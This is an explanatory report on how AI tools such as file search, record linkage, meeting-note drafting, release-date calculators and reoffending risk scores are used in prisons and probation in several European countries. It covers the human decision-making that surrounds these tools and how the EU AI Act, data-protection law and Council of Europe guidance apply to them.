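# Using AI to help administer criminal sentences and judicial measures while a human keeps the final decision

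## How sentences and judicial measures are carried out, and who decides

Sentence execution means carrying out the sentence a criminal court has imposed, in custody or in the community. It covers prison terms and judicial measures, which are the other obligations and restrictions a court can order, such as supervision by a probation officer, treatment, a ban on entering certain places or an electronic tag. Prison and probation services, prosecutors, judges and parole boards do this work. They keep the sentenced person's file, calculate dates, supervise the person, and decide on leave, release and what happens when someone breaks a condition.

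Services already keep their records on computers, and some now use or plan to use artificial intelligence and related software to search files, draft notes, calculate release dates, estimate the risk of reoffending or report that someone has left a permitted area. The final decision, the act that changes a person's legal position, stays with an official, a judge or a board (the decision-maker). How much a tool can influence that decision depends on who writes the documents that lead up to it, which is easiest to see by following a single case.

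### One case from judgment to the end of supervision

A French criminal court sentences Marc, an invented man, to three years in prison for burglary. France is a convenient setting because *Rapport d'information sur l'exécution des peines* (Schalck, Harribey and Vérien, 2025), written for the law committee of the French Senate, covers the whole process of carrying out sentences there.

The court issues a deferred warrant, so Marc does not go to prison immediately. Within a month he must appear before the public prosecutor, who sets the date he enters prison. In France the prosecutor is responsible for ensuring that sentences are carried out. A separate sentence-execution office gives Marc a statement listing his penalties before he leaves the courthouse, provided his hearing ends before the office closes, generally at six in the evening.

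On the day Marc reports to prison, registry staff check that he is the man named in the order and enter him in Genesis, the national prison database, which staff fill in by hand. His earlier convictions are in a separate system, the national criminal record, and the head of the local probation service can receive the full extract. If someone attaches a namesake's conviction to Marc's file or overlooks a second sentence, the mistake will appear in every later document.

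The registry then works out his dates and writes them on a sentence sheet. A specialised judge, the *juge de l'application des peines* (the "sentence judge" from here on), reviews Marc's situation at least once a year and can take off up to six months for each year of imprisonment if he has behaved well and made serious efforts towards reintegration. An advisory panel, the sentence-execution commission, gives its opinion first. The registry recalculates the dates after each of the judge's decisions.

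Meanwhile, the prison administration chooses Marc's prison, which determines how strict his regime is. A probation counsellor assesses his material, family and social situation and uses the assessment to plan his supervision. The probation service must send this plan to the sentence judge.

After about a year, Marc asks for a few days' leave to see his family and a possible employer. His counsellor reports on the address, the job offer and his conduct. The commission then gives its opinion, and the judge grants or refuses the leave in a written order.

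Because Marc's sentence is no longer than five years, the judge must examine his case again once he has served two thirds of it, whether or not he has asked. The judge can let him serve the rest on conditional release, at home under electronic monitoring, in an outside placement, or in semi-liberty, where he goes out for work or training and otherwise stays in the establishment. The judge can refuse only if release would compromise the aims that the code of criminal procedure sets for sentence execution, such as preventing new offences. Marc may also refuse to serve the rest of his sentence in one of these ways.

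Suppose the judge chooses conditional release. The order lists Marc's conditions, and the counsellor checks them against appointments, payslips and treatment certificates. If Marc misses two appointments in a row, the counsellor writes an incident report. The judge reads it, can ask Marc to explain, and then keeps the conditions, changes them, or ends the release and sends him back to prison. If there is no such incident, supervision ends on the date on the sentence sheet and the service closes the file.

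Almost all the documents used in carrying out a sentence or judicial measure come from people who have no power to decide. Before the judge signs an order, a registry clerk, a counsellor and a commission have already selected what the judge will read. An AI tool that helps any of them can therefore change the outcome without changing the judge's formal authority.

### Where the power to decide sits in other countries

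Spain resembles France on this point. A judge for prison supervision has exclusive power over conditional release and its revocation, and bases decisions on reports from the prison's treatment board and the prosecutor.

In England and Wales, HM Prison and Probation Service runs both prisons and probation. For most people with a fixed-length sentence, legislation sets the release point, so their release date is calculated without a review of their case. The independent Parole Board decides on release for others, including people serving life sentences. Probation staff do much of the paperwork around these decisions. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes this work in *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025). A probation practitioner may write a pre-sentence report for the court, then records risks and needs in the Offender Assessment System,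 a standard instrument, and completes a sentence plan within 15 working days of the first appointment. Before a prisoner's release, the practitioner also identifies the licence conditions, which are the rules the person must follow outside prison.

Breaches there, such as missed appointments, can lead to one of two processes. Someone on licence after prison has three chances to re-engage, after which the practitioner can start an administrative recall to prison. Someone serving a community order has two chances and then has to go before a court, which sets the penalty.

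In the Netherlands, administrators make more of the decisions. The justice minister has been responsible for carrying out sentences since January 2020 and has delegated the task to the prison agency. According to Schalck and colleagues, the prison governor decides on most requests for leave, but must first ask the prosecution service for its opinion in some cases, including those involving serious sexual or violent offences. A central office of the prosecution service decides on conditional release. It must consult the governor and the probation service, and ask victims whether they have wishes about the release.

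Dutch probation officers advise on these decisions but do not make them. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security's investigation of algorithms in probation between January and October 2025, describes how three probation organisations report to prosecutors and courts on suspects and convicted people. The organisations recommend special conditions, such as a location ban or treatment, that could reduce the risk of reoffending. The prosecutor may use the advice when demanding a sentence, and the judge decides whether to follow it.

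Suppliers and services like to call a tool "advisory", but the word needs care because the checks that follow a tool's output vary. A prosecutor and a judge still review an estimate that a Dutch officer puts in a pre-sentence report, whereas an English practitioner who reads a summary of missed appointments may then trigger a recall without a hearing first.

### Why services look to software

The most obvious reason is workload. In March 2025 the Probation Service in England and Wales supervised 241,540 people. It had 5,636 full-time-equivalent probation officers, the qualified grade that handles the higher-risk cases. That was 79% of the target, a shortfall of 1,479. The caseload had stayed roughly level since 2021, but it had become harder. Among people supervised in the community whose risk level was known, the share rated as a high or very high risk of serious harm rose from 12% in June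 2021 to 22% in December 2024. The National Audit Office reports that in an average month of 2024-25, 46 of the 108 local units were not delivering all the supervision tasks required of them.

The agency had also underestimated how long the work takes. In 2024 it calculated that its earlier plans had set the number of staff needed for supervision about 34% too low, or some 5,400 posts. Even after recruiting and cutting supervision for some groups, it expected to be 3,150 short of the roughly 15,000 staff needed in 2026-27. All of these figures predate the Sentencing Act 2026, and the auditors expected the planned legislation to add significantly to the workload.

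The response is a programme to cut probation workloads by 25%, which includes an AI transcription tool meant to reduce the time staff spend on administration. Writing up meetings faster saves officers some time, but it doesn't fill the 1,479 vacant posts. The agency no longer expects digital and process changes, or the new sentencing policy, to reduce workloads as much as it originally hoped, and accepts that it will have to make bolder choices about what probation does.

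French probation has a milder version of the same problem. Counsellors supervised an average of 65.5 people each in April 2025, down from 81 in 2018 but above the European standard of 60 cited by Schalck and colleagues. Staff unions put the figure at 90 after accounting for sick leave and part-time work, and some local services exceed 100.

The senators' main complaint, though, is about the law. They list seven major reforms between 2007 and 2023, some meant to make punishment tougher and others to reduce prison overcrowding. As an example of the result, a magistrates' union described a man with a job and a home who has several sentences that add up to thirteen months. The procedure for adjusting a sentence before prison only covers terms of up to twelve months, so he has to be imprisoned. He qualifies for an adjustment from his first day there, because the limit for people already in prison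 is two years. But the hearing may take four months to arrange, and by then he may have lost his job and home. Professional bodies also described judges who revoke a suspended sentence and must then organise the same person's release, under an almost automatic release scheme that Parliament created in 2021.

The same union also said that reforms take effect before anyone has updated the ministry software that staff use to apply them. The databases do not exchange data, so statisticians have to match Genesis with the criminal record to learn about the sentences of people leaving prison. The ministry did not expect to have figures for people released in 2021 until the spring of 2026.

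This is a good argument for tools that calculate dates and connect records. But if the law changes and a calculator isn't updated, it will produce wrong dates for everyone the change affects, and the ministry has already had trouble keeping its existing software current.

The Inspectorate reports that Dutch probation organisations adopted risk scores for a different reason, to make their advice more structured and less dependent on gut feeling. Officers often never find out whether the people they wrote about reoffended, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes. A score adds information about what similar people did. This argument for using scores would hold even without staff shortages, but it depends entirely on the scores being accurate.

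### The kinds of tool

Search tools find documents or options that match a request. Dutch probation uses one to propose places for community service. It compares travel distance, the person's availability and the openings at each project, and takes certain personal problems into account (some people should not work near children). The officer then chooses from the list it displays. Record linkage is a harder task, in which software estimates whether records in different databases belong to the same person. French statisticians face this problem with Genesis and the criminal record. Names have variant spellings and people share birthdays, so someone may need to confirm a link.

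A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that produces summaries, notes or answers. Marc's counsellor might use one to turn a recorded interview into a note, or to condense four years of reports before a hearing. The output usually reads well whether or not it is correct. It can include claims that are not in the source, and it can omit an important detail.

Rule-based calculators apply written legal rules step by step and give the same answer for the same inputs. They are a natural fit for preparing Marc's sentence sheet. Such a program doesn't learn from data, and many people would not call it AI. Its errors come from wrong inputs or wrongly written rules, and a wrongly written rule repeats the error in every case it covers.

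A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely people with given characteristics are to reoffend within a set period. Dutch probation uses OxRec, which researchers at Oxford University developed, in all its advice and supervision work. The officer enters thirteen characteristics, including age, sex and substance misuse, and the program returns a probability of reoffending within two years and a category of low, medium or high. Officers use three further instruments for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. A score describes a group of people who resemble Marc on the characteristics entered, so officers cannot know from it what Marc himself will do.

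In the Netherlands, about 3,500 people wore an electronic tag at some point in 2024. Monitoring software compares incoming signals with the conditions in an order and alerts staff to a mismatch, for example when a tag transmits from inside a forbidden zone or is not detected at home during a curfew. An alert does not by itself show that the person broke the condition, because the tag's battery may have run out or the person's bus may have been late.

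Some of these tools warn of events that have happened or may happen, and they can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a warning about something that did not or does not happen, such as a high score for a man who never reoffends or an alert for a man who was at home. A missed case is an event the tool gave no warning of. If a service sets the tool to react to weaker signs, it will miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms, and requiring stronger signs has the opposite effect. The two mistakes also harm different people, since a false alarm may keep someone in prison who could safely have left, while a missed case may mean a new victim.

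The proportion of warnings that turn out to be false depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a group in which the event happens. According to the Dutch prison service's figures for 2023, the base rate for reoffending within two years of leaving prison was 26.6%. The rate is far lower for serious violent offences by people on short leave. Even a fairly accurate tool will then produce mostly false alarms, because the people who won't commit such an offence far outnumber those who will. A score that works tolerably for general reoffending may therefore be close to useless for a rare crime.

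### Analysing, checking and deciding

People often say a human remains "in the loop", which doesn't specify what the human does. Human involvement includes at least three separate acts, which different people may perform.

Analysing the file means reading the documents and forming a view of the case. Marc's counsellor does this when she notices that his two missed appointments fell in the week his employer changed his shifts. Checking a tool's output means comparing it with the file and accepting, correcting or rejecting it before anyone uses it. If a language model has written that Marc "repeatedly failed to attend", the counsellor checks the attendance record, finds two absences with a reason, and corrects the wording. Deciding means using the legal power to change Marc's position, and in his case only the judge can do that.

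A check covers less than an analysis. Someone who checks a summary line by line will catch a false statement, but may never notice that the summary omits the letter from the employer. A registry clerk who confirms that she entered the right sentence length in a calculator still cannot see whether the program applies a repealed rule, so someone has to test the program itself to find that sort of error.

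The Dutch procedure for OxRec shows how the acts can be hard to tell apart. Officers are instructed to compare their own estimate of the risk with the program's. They may then adopt the program's estimate or override it, giving reasons. This works as a safeguard only if officers form their own estimate before they see the program's. An officer who looks at the score first and then considers whether she disagrees has checked an output without doing the analysis, and the judge who receives her report cannot easily tell. The Inspectorate did not investigate how much the scores influenced officers' advice or how much weight prosecutors and courts gave that advice, so the size of this risk in the Netherlands is unknown.

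Heavy workloads make this worse, because an officer supervising ninety people has good reason to use a tool to analyse the files and only check its output, sometimes quickly. The judge may assume that the officer has read the whole file. Both then rely on an analysis that no person made, even though a qualified officer signed the report and the right judge signed the order.

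## Choosing what a tool may do and finding which rules apply

It is safer for a service to start from the task than from a product, because the same language model can be harmless when it finds a payslip in Marc's file and dangerous when it describes his attitude for a judge. Often, though, a supplier demonstrates a note-taker and managers then look for places to use it. Starting from the task also helps with compliance. European law attaches most of its duties to a tool's purpose, so a service that has described the task properly has already done a good part of the legal work.

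### Four things to write down before buying

Before the purchase, someone who does the work, such as a registry clerk or a counsellor, should write down the task the tool will perform, the decision its output will inform, the harm a wrong output could cause, and whether anyone could notice and reverse the error in time. One page per task is enough.

The description of the tool's task has to be narrow. "Supporting case management" could cover anything from finding a letter to recommending recall, while "drafting a note of a supervision meeting from a recording, for the counsellor to correct the same day" makes clear what the tool may not do. The writer of the description identifies the decision the tool could affect by following its output from document to document until it reaches someone who can change the person's legal position.

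How much freedom a tool can have usually depends on whether someone can notice its errors. A human check is a real safeguard when the person who receives the output can see the mistake. Some mistakes can't be seen in a single case, so only a test on many cases will find them, and telling staff to be careful does very little. Reversing an error means undoing its effect. A clerk can correct a date in a minute, but she can't give someone back three weeks he should have spent at home.

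Marc's counsellor uses a file search tool to find documents about his job for her report on his request for leave. An irrelevant result does no harm because she will notice when she opens it. If the tool misses a relevant letter, that is worse, because she has no reason to suspect the letter exists and the judge may refuse the leave without it. A service could let staff search freely but forbid them to write anything unfavourable that relies only on an empty search result to show that a document doesn't exist.

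Meeting notes are used in later reports, sometimes years afterwards, so it is sensible to require the counsellor to correct each draft before it enters the file. She was at the meeting and can spot a false sentence if she reads the draft that afternoon, but probably not a week and forty meetings later.

There may be no later decision after a release date is calculated, as with most fixed-length sentences in England and Wales. A wrong date means the prisoner is detained unlawfully or released too early, and prisoners are unlikely to report a date that is too early. A clerk cannot see a wrongly programmed rule, so before anyone relies on the calculator, the service has to test it against cases that experts have worked out by hand.

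Errors in risk scores are the hardest to notice. If a score gives a man a 40% chance of reoffending, what he goes on to do can't show that the score was wrong. If a judge keeps him in prison because of the score, he can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble. The Dutch probation service ran the risk tool OxRec about 43,500 times a year with programming faults that dated from 2018, and the faults were discovered only when inspectors examined the software.

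On this reasoning, an understaffed service would start by using AI for notes and searches, where its staff can catch many of the errors, and leave risk scores until last.

### What practitioners say they want

Some practitioners would rank risk prediction much higher. Contreras Román and Pérez Domínguez (2025), in *Explorando las percepciones de jueces y profesionales penitenciarios*, asked two small groups in Spain which uses of algorithmic tools had the most potential in their work. One group was made up of three provincial court judges and one investigating judge. The other had a prison director, an educator, a lawyer and two psychologists, from five prisons. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and held the sessions online between May and September 2024.

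The judges and prison staff ranked ideas using the nominal group technique, which is meant to stop senior or talkative members from dominating. Participants write down ideas alone, present and clarify them, and then each pick five and score them from five points down to one. Each person had 15 points to give, so the four judges had 60 in total and the five prison staff had 75.

The judges gave the most points (10) to predicting risk when deciding on precautionary measures, which are restrictions imposed before trial. They gave 8 points each to help with carrying out prison sentences, a drafting assistant for rulings, and transcription of hearings. The prison staff gave the most points (10) to a quick search for case law and legal commentary, and 9 each to two uses concerned with the risk of relapse and reoffending. Designing treatment plans and predicting violence by high-risk prisoners followed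 with 8.

When asked about obstacles, the judges gave 11 points each to training for judicial staff and level of transparency, and 10 to bias. The prison staff gave 16 points to transparency and 12 to discrimination against vulnerable groups. Protecting jobs received no points.

The researchers had expected routine paperwork to rank first, but concluded that professionals want help with difficult decisions more than with routine work. Nine people is a small sample for that conclusion. The prison group's top idea got all its points from two of the group's five members, who each ranked it first. The invitation also described the study as one about *predictive* algorithms, which may have prompted participants to think of risk prediction. None of the judges supervised prison sentences, and neither group had much experience with such tools. The study is more useful as a list of topics to raise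 with one's own staff than as a ranking, though its list of obstacles suggests that a service will struggle to introduce a score it cannot explain.

### The Council of Europe's recommendation

The text closest to this field is the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024), which deals specifically with AI in prisons and probation. The Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, is separate from the EU and includes the United Kingdom.

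The recommendation has nine basic principles. Tools should respect dignity and human rights, comply with the law and avoid discrimination, and someone should be liable for unlawful harm. Services should use tools only where strictly necessary and in the way that least affects rights. The tools' logic and results should be open to scrutiny and reasonably explainable, and people whose rights a decision affects should have access to human review and a complaint procedure. Data should be accurate and representative, the technology should support good relations between staff and offenders, and users should understand the basics of the tools they use.

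The text is more definite about risk assessment. Services should use the results only to manage risk, and "appropriately designated professionals" should make the decisions that follow, without automating them. Software may manage files and send automatic alerts about breaches if this improves monitoring and decision-making, but the professionals keep final responsibility. Tools for planning treatment or booking appointments should not replace regular face-to-face contact.

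If a transcription tool saves a counsellor four hours a week, she can spend that time with the people she supervises, or her managers can give her more cases. The recommendation's emphasis on contact supports the first use and is hard to reconcile with the second if it leaves people with less contact.

These principles are not binding. The Committee of Ministers recommends only that governments "be guided" by them, so a prisoner cannot win a case just by showing that a service ignored one. The standard of strict necessity is also hard to take literally, since few services could prove that they strictly need a note-taker. But the recommendation covers points that binding law covers in little detail, such as staff contact. The Committee also urges independent evaluation at regular intervals, with the cost included in the initial funding. A buyer can write requirements for staff contact and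 evaluation into a contract.

### Does a fixed formula count as AI?

The binding rules in the EU come mainly from the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in 2024. It applies only to AI systems, and there is still dispute over whether the most consequential probation tools qualify.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The Dutch probation organisations argued that OxRec falls outside this definition because it does not keep learning. The Inspectorate answered in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that adaptation is optional, because the definition says only that a system "may" adapt.

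Whether OxRec infers anything is harder to decide. Its developers used data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners to produce a fixed set of weights through Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s that estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with an event over time. In the version for violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the score and drug misuse adds 0.4117, and a formula converts the total into a probability. The Inspectorate regards this as supervised machine learning because a program derived the weights from past cases with known outcomes, and it concludes that OxRec is an AI system. It concludes that the three sexual-offence instruments (STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007) are not AI systems, because humans devised their scoring rules.

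In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) find the argument about OxRec persuasive at first sight but less certain than the Inspectorate suggests. In a Cox regression, people decide beforehand which characteristics count and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network can find from the data that, say, young men with many convictions form a separate group. This difference might justify calling OxRec statistics and leaving it outside the Act. But computer scientists routinely classify equally simple methods as machine learning, including one common in spam filters, so the label depends partly on who is using it. The European Commission's guidelines support a broad reading, but they are not binding, and Bijlsma and colleagues think a narrower one is also defensible.

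They are more critical of the line between OxRec and the other three instruments, which also rest on statistical research. The Act's exception for rules written entirely by people seems to them aimed at things like a database filter that lists last month's customers. They don't offer a solution. A broad definition of AI could bring much of the everyday statistics in education, lending and medicine under the Act, while a narrow one would leave out scores that affect a person's liberty, which the Act was partly written to control. The EU's Court of Justice will have to decide how broad the definition is.

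The prudent course is for a service to hold every reoffending score to the high-risk standard now, without waiting for the Court. A score affects a prisoner in the same way whether a regression or a committee chose its weights, yet under the current Dutch position two scores in the same report can fall under different rules. Meeting the high-risk standard takes time and paperwork, but any service ought to do most of that work (testing, documentation, training) before using a score on people anyway.

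### Which tools are high-risk

The Act reserves its strictest duties, short of a ban, for high-risk systems, which Annex III lists by purpose. The annex's section on law enforcement covers prisons and probation because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties. This section includes systems that assess someone's risk of offending, reoffending or becoming a victim, their personality traits, or their past criminal behaviour. The section on justice covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case.

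Article 6(3) makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. It can apply to a tool that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decision without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, include indexing, searching and speech processing as preparatory work. A supplier that relies on the exception must document why.

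The exception does not apply to a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or likely behaviour. A reoffending score does this, so a listed system that produces one is high-risk even if the score is called "preparatory".

Applied to the four tasks, the rules give roughly this result:

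| Task | Likely position under the AI Act | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| File search | Outside the list for probation staff; probably within the exception when a judge uses it | The tool ranks or labels people |
| Meeting notes | Usually outside the list | The tool adds comments on personality, remorse or risk |
| Release dates | A purely rule-based calculator is probably not AI | A language model reads the judgment and supplies the inputs |
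| Risk scores | High-risk if the formula counts as AI | Reliance on profiling alone, which the Act bans |

The entry for release dates shows why a tool's legal class cannot replace the harm analysis. One wrong rule in a release-date calculator can cause hundreds of people to be detained unlawfully, yet the Act may not apply to the calculator.

The ban in the last row, from Article 5, covers AI systems that predict whether someone will commit an offence solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. The Inspectorate considers that OxRec fits this description at first glance and falls outside the ban only because the officer's final estimate also draws on other information. The tool's legality therefore depends on the officer's own analysis, and a service whose officers merely copied the score would be moving from a high-risk use towards a prohibited one.

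### Oversight, impact assessment and dates

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The deployer, the organisation that uses the tool, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An override button does little to meet these requirements if officers do not know when the score is unreliable or need a manager's permission to depart from it.

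Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe the process the tool will serve, how long and how often they will use it, which groups it may affect and how it could harm them. They must also explain how humans will oversee the tool and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. A service that has completed the page on task, decision, harm and reversibility can use it as a first draft of this assessment.

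These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act after delays to the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements needed for compliance. According to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, the duties for Annex III uses were postponed by 16 months, which gives a new date of 2 December 2027.

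Tools already in use have longer to comply. Under the amended rule in *Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a system in service before the new date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A probation service that introduces a score in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years to comply, while one that introduces it a month later must comply immediately.

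This gives services bad incentives to rush to install tools before December 2027 and to avoid improving old ones. The Inspectorate recommends retraining OxRec periodically, and a retrained model might well count as a significant change, which would make the duties apply sooner. Delaying those duties would be a bad reason to keep using an outdated score until 2030.

Some rules already apply. The ban on prediction by profiling alone has applied since February 2025. Organisations also already have a duty to train staff, although the amendment weakened it. They previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they must only take measures to support that understanding. The amendment also gives deployers a legal basis to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which removes one obstacle to checking whether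 a score treats groups differently.

### When a score is itself the decision

Data-protection law applies whether or not a tool counts as AI. The Inspectorate found that all four Dutch risk instruments needed a data-protection impact assessment, including the three it does not consider AI, and that none had one.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with limited exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder to avoid this rule by having a person sign the decision, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

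A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The referring German court had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court was partly concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

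The reasoning applies only partly to criminal sanctions. The ruling interprets the GDPR, but prison services and other authorities that carry out criminal penalties generally fall under a separate directive, 2016/680. Article 11 requires states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on the person or significantly affect them, unless the law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Its wording is close enough to the GDPR's to make a similar interpretation likely, but the Court did not rule on the directive in SCHUFA. The ruling may apply more directly to Dutch probation, since the Inspectorate assessed the probation organisations against the GDPR itself.

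Reliance is harder to establish. Dutch officers' final ratings matched OxRec's in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024, but a competent officer would often agree with a decent score without having seen it. The officer's report also goes to a prosecutor and a judge, who have their own information and their own duty to give reasons. The bank in SCHUFA had no comparable review. Ordinary use of OxRec therefore probably falls outside the ruling, though how heavily the courts rely on the score is unknown.

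Other arrangements would be much closer to the bank case. Suppose a prison refuses short leave to everyone in the "high" category, and the governor signs the refusals in batches. The score determines the result, as it did at the bank, and the signature adds nothing. The same would be true if practitioners always responded to an automatic alert with a recall. A service can check its records for this by counting how often decision-makers depart from the tool's output and in which direction. If they almost never do, the service should assume that the tool determines the outcome until it can show otherwise.

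### The United Kingdom and the Spanish judges

Data-protection law, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended, sets the main limits on automated decisions in prisons and probation in England and Wales. The EU's AI Act does not bind these services. The data-protection rules for law enforcement also cover carrying out criminal penalties. Under them, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision results from profiling. The government can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

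The British approach is more permissive than the European one. An authority may take a significant adverse decision by automated means if it informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The authority can withhold these safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing the execution of a penalty, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. So an English practitioner who starts a recall after reading an automated summary must do more than click "confirm". If she has looked at the attendance record and could have chosen differently, her involvement is probably meaningful. The wording of the statute does not make clear how much less would be enough.

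Spain has gone further for its judges with Instruction 2/2026, which the governing council of the judiciary adopted on 28 January 2026. It lets judges use AI for support, but not to make judicial decisions autonomously, assess facts or evidence, or interpret and apply the law. Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026) discuss its practical implications in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin of a Spanish judges' association. Permitted uses include searching for legal information. Judges may use only systems supplied by the justice authorities or the council, subject to quality control and audit. They therefore may not use a commercial chatbot they signed up for at home, even if its answers are good.

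Montalbán Losada, a judge in Murcia, worries less about machines passing sentence than about judges who still sign the rulings while software chooses the sources and arranges the arguments. A list of approved systems does not prevent that. It also does not cover the people who prepare the judge's file, because the Instruction governs judges and not the prison's treatment board. Unless the prison administration has its own rule, a prison psychologist could write a report with a public chatbot, and a Spanish judge who may not use one could still decide on conditional release from that report.

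## Finding and linking a person's records

Someone preparing a report for a judge or parole board can miss a relevant note because it uses words they didn't search for, or because it is in a second file, under another name or number, that nobody knows belongs to the same person. Search tools help with the first problem and record linkage with the second. Services in England and Wales use both, and the Ministry of Justice has published a good deal about how they work.

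### Why records stay apart

Prisons, probation and the courts in England and Wales set up their databases separately and identify people in different ways. Prisons use a system called NOMIS and give each prisoner a NOMS number. Probation uses Delius and gives the same person a case reference number. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Prison Identifier and Delius*, software has to query both systems, find likely matches and add the NOMS number to the Delius record before the two systems can work together on a case. The criminal courts have two more systems, Libra and the Common Platform.

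Daniel Price, a fictional man, has a prison record under that name. His probation record is still under Daniel Hale because he gave his mother's surname at an earlier arrest. A program that links only records with the same full name and birth date will treat him as two people. If it links all records with the first name Daniel and the same birth date, it will combine the records of different people.

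Aliases are one reason a person's records may not match. Clerks also misspell names, people marry or move house, and staff who don't know a birth date may enter 1 January as an estimate.

### Searching Delius by meaning

Even a complete file can be hard to search. Probation staff record more than 40 million contacts a year in Delius, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Helping probation practitioners spend less time searching and more time supporting people* (2026). A contact is an entry in a person's log, such as an appointment or a drug test. Since October 2021, staff had been able to search a log for exact words, with some help from a hand-maintained list of synonyms and acronyms.

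The ministry's data scientists studied the record of these searches and found staff typing one related word after another, such as "smoking" and then "cigarettes", because a colleague might have used either. They called these "search flurries" and estimated that they and other gaps in the search took up a meaningful amount of staff time. The problem is worst for staff who take over a case, because they don't know which words their predecessor used or what old treatment programmes were called.

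In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice introduced a hybrid search, which combines keyword search with search by meaning. The ministry's *nDelius Contact Log Semantic Search*, an official transparency record, describes how search by meaning uses an embedding model, a kind of language model that turns text into numbers. When a practitioner saves a note, the model converts it into a list of 1,024 numbers. Its developers trained it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. When someone searches a person's log, the model converts the search words in the same way. The system then scores every note in the log for similarity to the search and returns those above a fixed threshold.

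An invented example with two numbers per text instead of 1,024 shows how the scoring works. Suppose "smoking" becomes (0.9, 0.1), a note about buying cigarettes becomes (0.8, 0.2) and a note about a late bus becomes (0.1, 0.9). The ministry's tests used cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow and scores how closely two arrows point in the same direction, with 1 for exactly the same direction. Compared with "smoking", the cigarettes note scores 0.99 and the bus note 0.22. With a threshold of 0.7, a search for "smoking" returns only the cigarettes note, although neither note contains the word.

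The keyword half of the search scores notes by how often they contain the search words, and gives rare words more weight. The search by meaning adds to these literal matches without removing any. The practitioner can sort the resulting list by relevance or date and open the notes she wants.

### What the ministry tested

Before the launch, probation practitioners labelled a sample of notes as relevant or irrelevant to five common search terms: accommodation, domestic abuse, police, safeguarding, and alcohol or drugs. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of returned notes that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant notes that the search returns). If a log contains 20 relevant notes and a search returns 25 notes, 15 of them relevant, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is 0.67.

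The hybrid search beat the other methods, though results varied by term. The ministry published this finding without the scores, and as of October 2025 nobody outside it had tested the tool. F1 is also a questionable main measure here because it weights precision and recall equally, when missing a relevant note is far worse than opening an irrelevant one. A service buying a similar tool should ask for its recall separately, including on search terms rarer than these five.

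The ministry's data scientists also tested the model for bias. They checked whether it associates groups such as men or women with ideas such as violence, and whether such associations affected searches on 30,000 real contacts. They found some differences but no overall evidence of systematic bias. Each search covers only one person's log, so the tool does not rank people against each other. But it could still leave out a note about a woman's violence that it would have returned if the note were about a man.

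The benefits since the launch are less clear than the Ministry of Justice implies in *Semantic Search*, a page promoting the tool, where it claims "faster, more accurate access to information". Use of the search has grown significantly, but the data scientists saw only small changes in the time lost to flurries and in the time between searches. They point out that flurries are hard to define, and that some old search habits continued because the new screen looked almost the same as the old one.

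Researchers then watched staff search live. The new search usually took less effort, but staff still had to choose good terms and judge the results, especially for broad subjects. This is decent evidence that people find the tool easier to use, but it doesn't show how many relevant notes they miss in daily work or whether their reports have improved. In March 2025, before the change, staff made about 5,000 searches each weekday. At that volume, a tool that missed something important in 1% of searches would do so 50 times a day.

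### Why an empty result proves little

A relevant note may score just below the threshold, perhaps because the writer used an unusual abbreviation or mentioned the subject in one line of a long entry. The search by meaning covers only the free-text notes, so if someone recorded an event by choosing an outcome from a menu and wrote no note, only the keyword search can find it. The Ministry of Justice's *Person Search Index From Delius* describes a full refresh of the index each week, with updates during the working day, so a very recent note may not be in the index yet. The information may also be in the prison's system or in a second Delius record under another surname, or nobody may have recorded it.

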